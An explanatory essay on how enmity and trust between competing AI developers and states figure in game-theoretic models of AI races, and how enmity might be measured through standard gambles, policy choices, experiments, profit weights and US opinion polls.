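# Measuring enmity and trust between competing AI developers and states

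## Enmity in models of AI races

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states try to be first to build a very powerful AI system, and can save time by skimping on safety. Several mathematical models of these races include a number for *enmity*, which is how much a competitor loses if a rival wins safely. On the usual scale, 0 means that the competitor does not care who wins, and 1 means that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster that ruins everyone. *Trust* is a separate quantity, the probability a competitor assigns to its rival preferring mutual cooperation to taking advantage of it. Both affect whether AI companies, or the United States and China, might slow down together. But modellers assume values for enmity, and nobody has estimated it directly.

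### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a number for enmity. It was a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. In its model, each of n teams draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with all values equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

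The winner then switches its AI on. The system works with probability s and causes a disaster for everybody with probability 1 − s. A team with capability 0.4 and safety 0.3 scores 0.1. A weaker team with capability 0.3 can beat it by lowering its safety to 0.1, but its AI then has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

The ceiling on ability, μ, determines how much ability matters. Cutting corners can add at most 1 to a team's score, so a reckless team can overtake a fully careful one of any ability if μ is 0.5, but rarely can if μ is 10.

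In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own. At e = 0.5, it values a rival's success halfway between its own success and a disaster. At e = 1, it is indifferent between a rival's success and a disaster, and above 1 it prefers the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmity above 1 but leave it out of their analysis.

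Enmity, e, is the difference in value to a competitor between its own win and a rival's safe win, divided by the difference between its own win and a disaster. A firm that values its own win at 100, a rival's safe win at 60 and a disaster at 0 has an enmity of 40/100, or 0.4. If the firm comes to believe that a disaster would be far worse, say −300, its enmity falls to 40/400, or 0.1, although its feelings about the rival have not changed. A low e can therefore reflect either goodwill toward the rival or fear of a disaster.

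Armstrong and colleagues work out how careful the teams will be by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The reasoning is simplest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the rival's AI would have worked with the same probability s but been worth e less. The team therefore gains ε × se/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so doubling the enmity halves the level of safety, as long as safety is below its maximum of 1.

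The chance of disaster then depends on what the teams know:

- **No information.** No team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 1 − μ/(en) while μ is below en, and 0 otherwise.
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x chooses safety x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weak teams are the reckless ones. The risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) while μ is below en − e + 1. From there on it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ).
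- **Public information.** Every team knows every capability. The leader chooses safety Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to be less safe than the leader by Δ, and at that point the added danger cancels what it would gain by winning. The risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) while μ is below e. From there on it is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

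### How much difference enmity makes

Take two teams and a ceiling of μ = 0.5, a race in which corner-cutting counts for more than talent. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

Reducing enmity (e) always lowers the risk, but the amount varies widely with what the teams know. Lowering e from 1 to 0.25 removes all of the risk when no team knows any team's strength, half of it when every team knows every team's strength, and about an eighth of it when each team knows only its own. The value of measuring e therefore also depends on what the teams know. When no team knows any team's strength, an analyst unsure whether e is 0.5 or 0.25 can't tell whether the risk is 50% or zero. The same uncertainty hardly matters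 when each team knows only its own strength.

Oddly, with these numbers the risk in the private column stays near two thirds even as e approaches 0. This is because the scores get closer together as enmity shrinks, so a team that added a little safety would fall behind almost any less capable rival it might be facing. Less capable teams are also less careful, so a team limits its own precautions to stop a more careless rival from winning, even if it doesn't dislike that rival at all.

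I would not lean on that floor, though.

The older model assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a better score only raises the odds of winning. Its formula for private information matches the older one when there is no luck. When luck plays any part, the formula gives full safety as enmity goes to zero. Very low enmity is therefore good for safety in a race that involves chance, whatever the competitors know.

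The ceiling μ matters as much as e does. When μ rises from 0.5 to 2 in the two-team race, the no-information risk is zero at every enmity up to 1, and the public-information risk at e = 0.5 drops from 0.67 to 0.23. Forecasting danger from a measurement of enmity therefore also requires some idea of how much a competitor gains by cutting corners.

Enmity can change which information policy is safer. In the table, private and public information are equally dangerous at e = 1, but public information is much safer at e = 0.25. At a higher μ and full enmity, secrecy is safer. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know about their capabilities where μ and enmity are both low, and keeping that knowledge secret where either is higher. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that luck matters too. In their simulation with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer until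 small leads become very decisive, after which secrecy is safer.

### What the model leaves out

The model uses the same fixed value of enmity, e, for every pair of teams. Real competitors surely feel more enmity toward some rivals than others. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb. The American government continued despite safety worries because it feared that Germany would build it first, and it would presumably not have taken the same risk to beat Britain. An American AI company might likewise feel differently about an American competitor than about a Chinese one, and an average of the two would not describe either accurately.

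The teams also cannot bargain by signing a treaty, paying each other off or merging partway through. Armstrong and colleagues say in a footnote that the model could give different pairs of teams different enmities or let the race unfold over time, and they recommend agreements as a way out of the equilibrium, but the model includes none of this. It also takes the enmity level e as given, without an explanation of where the number comes from.

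### What later models did with the number

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept enmity in their model, as η, and gave two reasons it can be high. Two states may already be rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing would badly damage a state's security. A state has little reason to cut corners over a next-generation fighter jet, even against a bitter enemy, because coming second would leave it only slightly worse off than coming first. Either cause can produce the same η, but each requires different evidence. Surveys of hostility can help measure existing rivalry, but they are almost no use for measuring how much losing would damage a state's security.

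Their model also lets the loser's carelessness contribute to the disaster, as it might if both sides run dangerous tests during the race. When it does, and small leads are decisive, the risk of disaster rises steeply as enmity increases from low levels, then levels off near certainty. In that kind of race, raising enmity from 0.1 to 0.3 would add much more risk than raising it from 0.7 to 0.9.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) extends the problem to a race over time between a leader and a laggard. If the two are only moderately hostile, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up. A highly hostile laggard that is close enough to the leader will gamble on the technology while still behind.

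*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) makes the most practical use of the enmity parameter. A windfall clause is a promise by AI firms to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. Suppose the winner donates a fraction τ of the prize, and d measures how much the firms dislike donating that money rather than keeping it, on the same scale as enmity. The firms then behave exactly as if their enmity had shrunk to (1 − τ)/(1 − τd) of its original value.

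If the firms pledge half the prize and d is 0.4, for example, the factor is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, which reduces an enmity of 0.5 to 0.31. In the table's two-team race with public information, this lowers the chance of disaster from 0.67 to 0.49. If the firms pledge everything, their effective enmity is zero and they choose full safety. Bova and colleagues also found that two firms with enmity 0.5 and μ = 2 would both be better off signing, even if they pledged the whole prize, as long as d is no higher than 0.4.

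On this account, part of the enmity parameter e is the money the loser misses out on, and a contract can change that amount. The result depends on the winner being able to share the prize, which is easier with profits than with military dominance.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replaces enmity with a "winner's advantage", W, which combines hostility, spill-over benefits to the loser and the speed at which victory turns into military power. It models two states that can either pause, which is perfectly safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. A catastrophe costs C.

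The older model already allowed a catastrophe to be much worse than losing, even though Roussel and colleagues present this as an improvement that comes from the separate C. Any enmity below 1 in the older model makes catastrophe worse than losing. A state's choices depend only on the ratio between the outcomes, and on the older scale W and C combine into a single number, e = W/(1 + C). For example, a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) has an enmity of 0.1 if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

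In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assign different positive payoffs to the first and second countries to build the technology. They criticise Armstrong and colleagues for not explaining the incentives behind the teams' investments. In their own model, investment decisions depend on the benefits of being first and the perceived risks of hurrying, with no separate term for hostility.

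In *To regulate or not* (2019), which belongs to a different line of work, only the unsafe developer bears the risk. The model has no shared disaster to compare a rival's victory with, so it cannot include enmity in this sense.

### Enmity, trust and ordinary competition

Enmity is a preference about who wins, whereas trust is a belief about what a rival will do. A government may be quite sure that its rival would keep a treaty and still dread that rival's victory. Two companies that would each be content to see the other succeed may still suspect each other of preparing to cheat. Armstrong and colleagues blur this distinction when they list "building trust between nations and groups" among the ways to reduce enmity. Building trust may well reduce enmity, but it could also change only what the two sides expect of each other and not their preferences. The windfall clause reduces enmity only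 if the losers trust the winner to pay what it pledged, and Bova and colleagues concede that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

The conditions that Roussel and colleagues derive show how enmity determines whether trust matters. Rewritten in terms of e, they give two thresholds for evenly matched states at the lower of the paper's two levels of technological uncertainty. Below an enmity of about 0.10, each state pauses whatever the other does. Above about 0.39, each races even if it is certain that the other has paused. Between those values, each state does what it expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this middle region the world of Trust, and it is the only one of the three in which trust affects the outcome. The exact boundaries depend on assumed numbers, such as the 15% risk, so they are not estimates for real states.

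*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, offers an argument for giving enmity less weight in models of AI races. It analyses a game in which each side either builds a superintelligence or does not. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The post shows that the AI race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of doom is high enough, and that this threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% chance of doom. Above it, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and the remaining difficulty is assurance, meaning whether each side can trust the other to hold back.

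The post and the model of Roussel and colleagues disagree because they define a pause differently. In the post, a joint pause leaves nobody with the technology, so a side tempted to cheat compares the status quo with a gamble on victory or doom, and neither option includes defeat. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a pausing state continues to compete more slowly and safely, and can still lose. Enmity therefore affects the temptation to cheat on an agreement to slow down, but not on an agreement to stop. Even under an agreement to stop, though, the fear of losing affects how much trust a side needs before it will hold back.

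Ordinary competition is harder to separate from enmity because the formula for e includes it. A firm that wants the revenue from being first has an enmity above zero even if it bears no ill will towards anyone. The value of e is the same whether a rival's win is bad for the firm because it loses market share or because it hates the rival, as long as the loss is equally large.

Competitors can also take risks for reasons that have little to do with how they see each other. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving the technology has negative expected value for them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that because the catastrophe falls on everyone, it cancels out of each player's decision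 about when to deploy, and the players race however large it is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, harm to others that a developer does not count, and the contest itself, and only the contest depends on having a rival. Haste alone is poor evidence of enmity, since a developer that rushes out a dangerous system may be greedy, impatient or frightened of a careless competitor.

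## Turning enmity into something measurable

A better measurement than haste would offer a competitor a choice in which nothing but enmity matters.

### The ideal question

Suppose the head of an AI company must choose between two futures. In one, a rival wins and its system works safely. In the other, the company wins, but its system causes a disaster with probability p. In the race model, the rival's safe win is worth 1 − e. The company's own win is worth 1 if the system works and 0 if it doesn't, so the gamble is worth 1 − p.

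The executive takes the gamble when p is tiny and lets the rival win when p is large. Her *indifference risk* is the value of p in between at which she has no preference. At that point 1 − p = 1 − e, so p = e. An executive who would accept at most a 20% risk of disaster to win has an enmity of 0.2. This result doesn't depend on how many teams are racing, what they know about each other or how much speed they gain by cutting corners.

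A respondent who wants the rival to win even when her own win carries no risk has a negative enmity, perhaps because she thinks the rival would use the technology better. One who would accept any risk, however high, has an enmity of at least 1. To measure it, the interviewer instead asks her to choose between a certain disaster and a gamble in which she wins with probability q and the rival wins safely otherwise. If she is indifferent, e = 1/(1 − q), so a q of 0.2 gives an enmity of 1.25.

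### The standard gamble and its biases

Health economists already ask this kind of question to measure how bad an illness is on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). In a *standard gamble*, a respondent chooses between living with the illness for certain and a treatment that either restores full health or kills at once. If the highest risk of death the respondent would accept is 25%, the illness has a value of 0.75. The same question measures enmity if a rival's safe victory replaces the illness, winning replaces full health, and disaster replaces death. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (2025) describes the method as generally having the strongest theoretical background of the choice-based methods, because it follows directly from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

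Interviewers find the answer in steps. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* (2025), a study of breast reconstruction, an interviewer might first offer a patient a choice between a certain good result and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent result and a 5% chance of a poor one. If she chose the gamble, the odds changed to 90 and 10, and so on until she preferred the certain result. The interviewers also used a chained version, which replaces the worst outcome with a milder one and then values the milder outcome in a second gamble.

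Chaining could help measure very low enmities, since people may struggle to tell a 1% risk of disaster from a 2% risk. Suppose an official would accept up to a 10% risk of a serious but recoverable AI accident to win. Suppose she would also accept up to a 10% risk of full disaster to win rather than suffer that accident for certain. Her enmity is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01.

People don't answer questions about gambles the way the theory requires, though. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured two departures in 97 students. The typical student showed loss aversion, giving a loss about twice the weight of an equal gain. Students also tended to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Both departures make people too reluctant to gamble.

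Loss aversion alone can substantially change the enmity inferred from an answer. Suppose someone treats the rival's safe victory as the baseline and will accept at most a 20% risk of disaster. They have a 0.8 chance of gaining e and a 0.2 chance of losing 1 − e, but the loss counts double. Setting 0.8e equal to 0.4(1 − e) gives an enmity of 0.33, compared with 0.2 if the answer is taken at face value.

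When Lipman and colleagues corrected for both departures, the average values of three illnesses fell from 0.75, 0.71 and 0.52 to 0.51, 0.46 and 0.32. Corrections of that size would raise enmity from 0.25 to 0.49, or from 0.48 to 0.68. These figures are not reliable enough to apply directly to AI, because they come from students thinking about chronic illness, and 29 of the 97 students valued some illness below another that was at least as bad in every respect. The direction of the correction is more useful than its size, and it means that a raw gamble probably understates enmity.

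The correction assumes that people measure gains and losses from the certain outcome, and even its direction depends partly on that baseline. An American official who takes American leadership for granted would see both a rival's victory and a disaster as losses, so the extra weight on losses would cancel out.

### Doubt about the rival's safety

The ideal question stipulates that the rival's system works, but a real competitor may doubt that it does. This uncertainty matters a lot for measurement. Armstrong and colleagues leave it out of their race model, though they mention in a footnote that uncertainty about safety levels could be added.

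Let r be the respondent's probability that the rival's system works safely. Letting the rival win is now worth (1 − e)r, because with probability 1 − r it ends in disaster. Setting this equal to 1 − p gives an indifference risk of 1 − (1 − e)r. With e = 0.2 and r = 0.7, the indifference risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. An observer who ignored the respondent's doubt about safety would take 0.44 as the enmity, more than twice the true value. The table gives this *apparent enmity* for several cases.

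| True enmity | r = 1 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The error is (1 − e)(1 − r), so it is largest for competitors with the least enmity. A company that would be perfectly happy for a rival to succeed, but thinks the rival has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, looks as hostile as a company with an enmity of 0.5 and no such doubts.

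Enmity and doubt about the rival's safety also call for different remedies. When e = 0.2 and r = 0.7, inspections that convinced the respondent of the rival's safety would lower the indifference risk from 0.44 to 0.20. Removing all the enmity but none of the doubt would lower it only to 0.30.

Two questions can separate enmity from distrust. How likely is the rival's system to work safely? If it were certain to work safely, what risk of disaster would you accept to win instead? It also helps to ask the second question without assuming the rival's system is safe, as a check. A respondent who puts r, the probability that the rival's system works safely, at 0.7 and answers 0.44 to both versions has probably ignored the assumption.

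An analyst who has only the ordinary answer can try to calculate enmity from it with e = 1 − (1 − p)/r, but this requires a good estimate of r. An answer of 0.44 implies an enmity of 0.07 if r is 0.6 and 0.30 if r is 0.8.

The interviewer must also explain what "safely" covers, because many people's fears about a rival probably mix two dangers. If a rival state's AI does what its makers intend, and they use it to dominate everyone else, the respondent's loss belongs in e. If the system escapes its makers' control, the danger belongs in r.

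### What a choice of policy implies

Governments and companies are unlikely to take part in a standard gamble, but they choose between going faster and being more careful. An analyst can use such a choice to bound e if they know what the chooser expected from each option.

Suppose a policy gives a competitor a chance w of winning, and whoever wins has a safe system with probability s. If the system is safe, the competitor gets 1 if it wins and 1 − e if it loses, which averages 1 − e(1 − w). If the system isn't safe, everyone gets 0. The policy is therefore worth s(1 − e(1 − w)) to the competitor.

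A slow policy with s = 0.95 and w = 0.4 is worth 0.95 − 0.57e, and a fast one with s = 0.85 and w = 0.7 is worth 0.85 − 0.255e. The slow policy is better when 0.315e is less than 0.10, so someone who prefers it has an enmity below about 0.32, and someone who prefers the fast policy has an enmity above that.

A single choice gives only an upper or lower bound on a person's enmity, but several choices can narrow the range. If the same person would switch to a fast policy whose safety was 0.90 instead of 0.85, her enmity must be above 0.17, which puts it between 0.17 and 0.32.

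This calculation assumes that the winner's system is equally safe whoever wins. That might hold for a treaty that slows both sides, but it poorly describes a company slowing down alone. Suppose the policies change only the company's own safety, and the rival's system works with probability r whatever the company does. Preferring the slow policy then implies an enmity below 0.28 if r is 1, and below 0.20 if r is 0.9. If r is 0.7, even a company with no enmity should go fast, because it trusts its own rushed system more than the rival's. An analyst who assumed equal safety would wrongly conclude from that choice that the company's enmity was above 0.32.

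The analyst must also know the chooser's beliefs about winning, which outsiders seldom know. If the person who chose the slow policy thought that speed would raise her chance of winning to only 0.5 rather than 0.7, her choice shows only that her enmity is below 0.69. The analyst must also assume that nothing else drove the choice, such as a legal duty, a shortage of chips or an executive's bonus.

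### Conduct in a simulated race

Researchers can use an experiment to check how far conduct reflects enmity, because they set the payoffs themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them anonymously as the heads of two competing companies. Of those recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

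In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more straight away. Players got 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 units and the other got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk for their group, which was 10%, 60% or 90%.

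The results didn't support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. A group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the experimenters added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference.

The rival's last move did predict Unsafe choices. In the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 70%. Being behind also predicted Unsafe choices, as the title says, but that result is fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. This is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant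 (p = 0.11) if the regression leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. These analyses are also exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as cause and effect.

The payoffs stayed fixed while the players' conduct changed. A loser kept only the earnings from the rounds, typically under 20 units, while a winner got well over 100 and a winner with a setback got nothing. In money terms, losing was nearly as bad as a setback, which corresponds to an enmity of roughly 0.9 for every player in every round. But the same player might choose Safe when level with a careful rival and Unsafe after the rival had cut a corner. An observer who inferred enmity from those choices would think it had risen sharply between rounds.

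The experiment matches the race model only loosely, because a setback hurt only the winner and the players had no shared disaster to fear. Some players may also have come to resent a rival who cut corners. Still, the experiment gives good reason not to infer e directly from conduct. A competitor may take risks because it is behind, or seem friendly because it is ahead.

### The weight a firm puts on a rival's profit

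Economists who study competition have spent decades trying to estimate a similar number, the *profit weight*, which is the value a firm places on an extra dollar of a rival's profit compared with an extra dollar of its own. A weight of 0 means that the firm cares only about its own profit, and 1 means that it behaves as if the two had merged. A firm with a negative weight would give up some of its own profit to reduce the rival's. Weights can also exceed 1. Two firms can place different weights on each other's profit, as *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026) points out in a study of lithium suppliers, and enmity could be just as unequal.

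A simple case shows how a firm's profit weight relates to its enmity. Suppose the winner of a race earns a profit of 1, the loser earns nothing, and the firm loses D in a disaster. If the firm's profit weight is k, it values its own win at 1, the rival's win at k and a disaster at −D, so its enmity e is (1 − k)/(1 + D). A firm that is indifferent to its rival (k = 0) and would lose no more in a disaster than by losing the race (D = 0) has an enmity of 1. Estimating e therefore requires some idea of how the firm views a disaster, as well as an estimate of its profit weight.

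Economists estimate these weights in several ways, and the results don't always agree. One way is to calculate which weight would best serve a firm's owners. If the same investment funds own shares in two competitors, the funds gain little when one takes profit from the other. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2019), in *Common Ownership in America*, calculated that the average weight implied by overlapping shareholdings in large American companies rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to 0.7 in 2017. These weights measure owners' incentives, which managers may not act on. When the same economists studied the breakfast cereal market in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*, the assumption that each firm maximises only its own profit fitted the data better than the assumption that firms act on these weights.

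Another way is to work backwards from prices. Miller and Weinberg (2016), in *The Market Power Effects of a Merger*, studied American beer after the brewers Miller and Coors combined their operations in 2008. MillerCoors and its biggest competitor, Anheuser-Busch InBev, soon raised their prices sharply. Some increase was expected, because Miller and Coors no longer competed with each other and Anheuser-Busch InBev could raise its prices in response. Miller and Weinberg estimated how drinkers switch between brands, calculated how far prices should have risen if each brewer still cared only about its own profit, and compared that with the actual rise. They used the importers Modelo and Heineken to allow for changes in costs and demand that affected every brewer. The unexplained part of the rise implied that each brewer put a weight of about 0.26 on the other's profit, with a range of 0.25 to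 0.34 across their main versions of the demand model.

Two firms that expect to compete again next year may keep prices high because each fears a price war, and their conduct then looks like concern for the other's profit. The brewers' conduct therefore doesn't show that they had grown fond of each other. Miller and Weinberg interpret their result as coordination, but they can't entirely rule out that the recession, rather than the merger, made it possible.

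*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) examines batteries in electricity markets whose owners use the same company's bidding software. Where that company handled roughly 30% to 70% of the relevant capacity, the bids fitted joint profit maximisation better than each owner maximising its own profit, and most of the benefit went to batteries with a different owner. The bids reflected weight on a competitor's profit, regardless of how the owners felt about each other.

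Negative weights are closer to what most people mean by enmity. *Crushing the Competition* (Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen, 2025) looks for them in more than 350,000 executive pay contracts. A manager whose bonus depends on beating named competitors gains when those competitors do badly, and the contract's terms show by how much. The number of American listed firms with such relative targets rose from fewer than 200 in 2006 to over 550 in 2017. But only about a tenth of all performance targets were relative, and many compared the firm with a broad stock index instead of close competitors. Bongioanni and colleagues estimate that these contracts lower corporate profits by only about 0.1%.

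People also hurt competitors for reasons other than pay. In experiments reported in *Competitor Orientation*, J. Scott Armstrong (not the Armstrong behind the race model) and Collopy (1996) found that people making business decisions would sacrifice some of their own company's profit to beat or harm a competitor. This design comes closer to the ideal question than prices do, because it makes the sacrifice explicit.

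### What the available evidence records

For AI developers and states, the evidence is less direct than any of this. Opinion polls record stated preferences about racing and cooperating, but they help to measure e only to the extent that the questions specify the risk of disaster and the rival's safety. Surveys of AI researchers and security specialists can record beliefs about those two quantities, which an analyst needs in order to correct an estimate of apparent enmity. Speeches and policy papers are worded for an audience. Event data, agreements, joint safety work and lawsuits all record conduct, which can reflect trust, self-interest and who is ahead as well as enmity.

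## What the American and Chinese publics say

Opinion polls provide the most evidence on how Americans and Chinese see each other as rivals, but they are easy to misread. Pollsters have asked Americans whether their country should lead in AI and whether they would give up speed for safety. In China, they have asked mostly about the United States in general. No pollster seems to have offered people in either country the standard gamble, a choice between a safe win for the rival and a risky win for their own side.

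### Wanting to lead

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, though the share depends on the answer choices a survey gives them. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Of those surveyed, 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important (*What Americans think about the global AI race*). Answers differed even more by age than by party. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% said extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. The shares were 54% for Republicans and 34% for Democrats.

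RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, who answered on scales from 0 to 10. Asked how important American leadership in AI is, 37% answered 10 and 72% answered 6 or higher. Asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38% answered 10 and 72% answered 6 or higher.

The question about China comes closer to measuring enmity, because it concerns a rival's victory. People who knew more about AI put more weight on American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from general attitudes to China rather than fears about AI. If so, the worry reflects existing rivalry more than the damage a powerful technology could do to the loser. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat that damage as a separate cause of enmity. RAND's inference is a bit shaky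 because people rated their own familiarity with AI, and someone who has never used a chatbot may still fear what a powerful system would do under Chinese control.

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. In the survey, 79% of respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

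Support looks weaker when people can reject the idea of a race. American Compass, a conservative think tank, commissioned a poll in May 2026 that asked 1,000 registered voters how important it was to win the AI race with China. A quarter chose the answer that AI is not a race, because everyone benefits from technological progress. Another 32% called winning very important and 18% somewhat important, a total of 50%, compared with 77% for the equivalent answers in Pew's survey. Some of the gap may come from the word "winning" or from differences between the samples. Among Democrats, more chose "not a race" (35%) than "very important" (21%). Of the answers in these polls, "not a race" comes closest to expressing low enmity, since a person who thinks that everyone gains from progress presumably loses little when a rival makes it.

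Competition with China also ranks lower when people rate it alongside other goals. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC in September 2026. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

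None of these questions measures how much respondents would give up for leadership, so someone with an enmity of 0.05 and someone with an enmity of 0.9 can both call it extremely important.

### Giving up speed for safety

Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 80% of respondents, including 79% of Republicans, while 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Since 79% of the sample also wanted American AI to be more advanced than other countries', at least 59% must have wanted both the rules and the lead.

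Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a poll question that, unlike Gallup's, mentioned China. The polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might hand America's lead to China. More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them. In a March 2025 poll of 2,299 voters, a majority chose stricter rules even at some cost to American companies' competitiveness. A majority in that poll also wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's AI.

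Other pollsters got similar results with differently worded questions. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 8 in 10 favoured careful development to manage risks and 2 in 10 favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows them down, and 9% were opposed.

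Americans already wanted both things several years before ChatGPT was released. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* is a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 report on American attitudes to AI. In an experiment in the report, respondents read that an AI arms race was beginning and then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

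On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so a person's answer to one predicted almost nothing about their answer to the other. If both statements measured a single feeling of hostility, the correlation should have been strongly negative. A person who dreads a Chinese victory may reasonably want both a stronger military and an agreement that makes the race less dangerous.

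The experiment also tested whether a short news article could change people's minds. An article quoting a security official on the need to stay ahead had little effect. GovAI estimates that an article quoting Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. An article that paired the same risk with an appeal by Stephen Hawking to common humanity did not reduce agreement.

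Zhang and Dafoe came closer to measuring trust with one question, which asked how likely it is that the two countries can cooperate on particular problems. Average answers ranged from 40% for preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties to 48% for making AI systems share human values. But a low answer could reflect doubts about Washington as easily as doubts about Beijing.

### What the trade-off implies about enmity

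Choosing between rules and speed is choosing a policy, so a respondent's answer should put a bound on her enmity. The bound depends on how much she thinks the rules improve safety and reduce America's chance of winning, but the pollsters don't state either effect.

Suppose four people want to keep the rules but otherwise agree only that, with rules, the winner's system has a 95% chance of being safe and that, without rules, the United States has a 70% chance of winning.

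| What the person thinks of the rules | Chance of safety without rules | Chance of a US win with rules | Her enmity is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no benefit, high cost | 0.94 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Some benefit, high cost | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Some benefit, low cost | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Large benefit, low cost | 0.70 | 0.6 | 1.47 |

Someone who sees almost no benefit in the rules would keep them only if she hardly minded who won, while someone who sees a large benefit and little downside would keep them even if she thought a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster. Gallup's 80% could therefore feel almost no enmity or a great deal. For the 9% who chose speed, we can infer only that their enmity exceeds a threshold that depends on their own beliefs.

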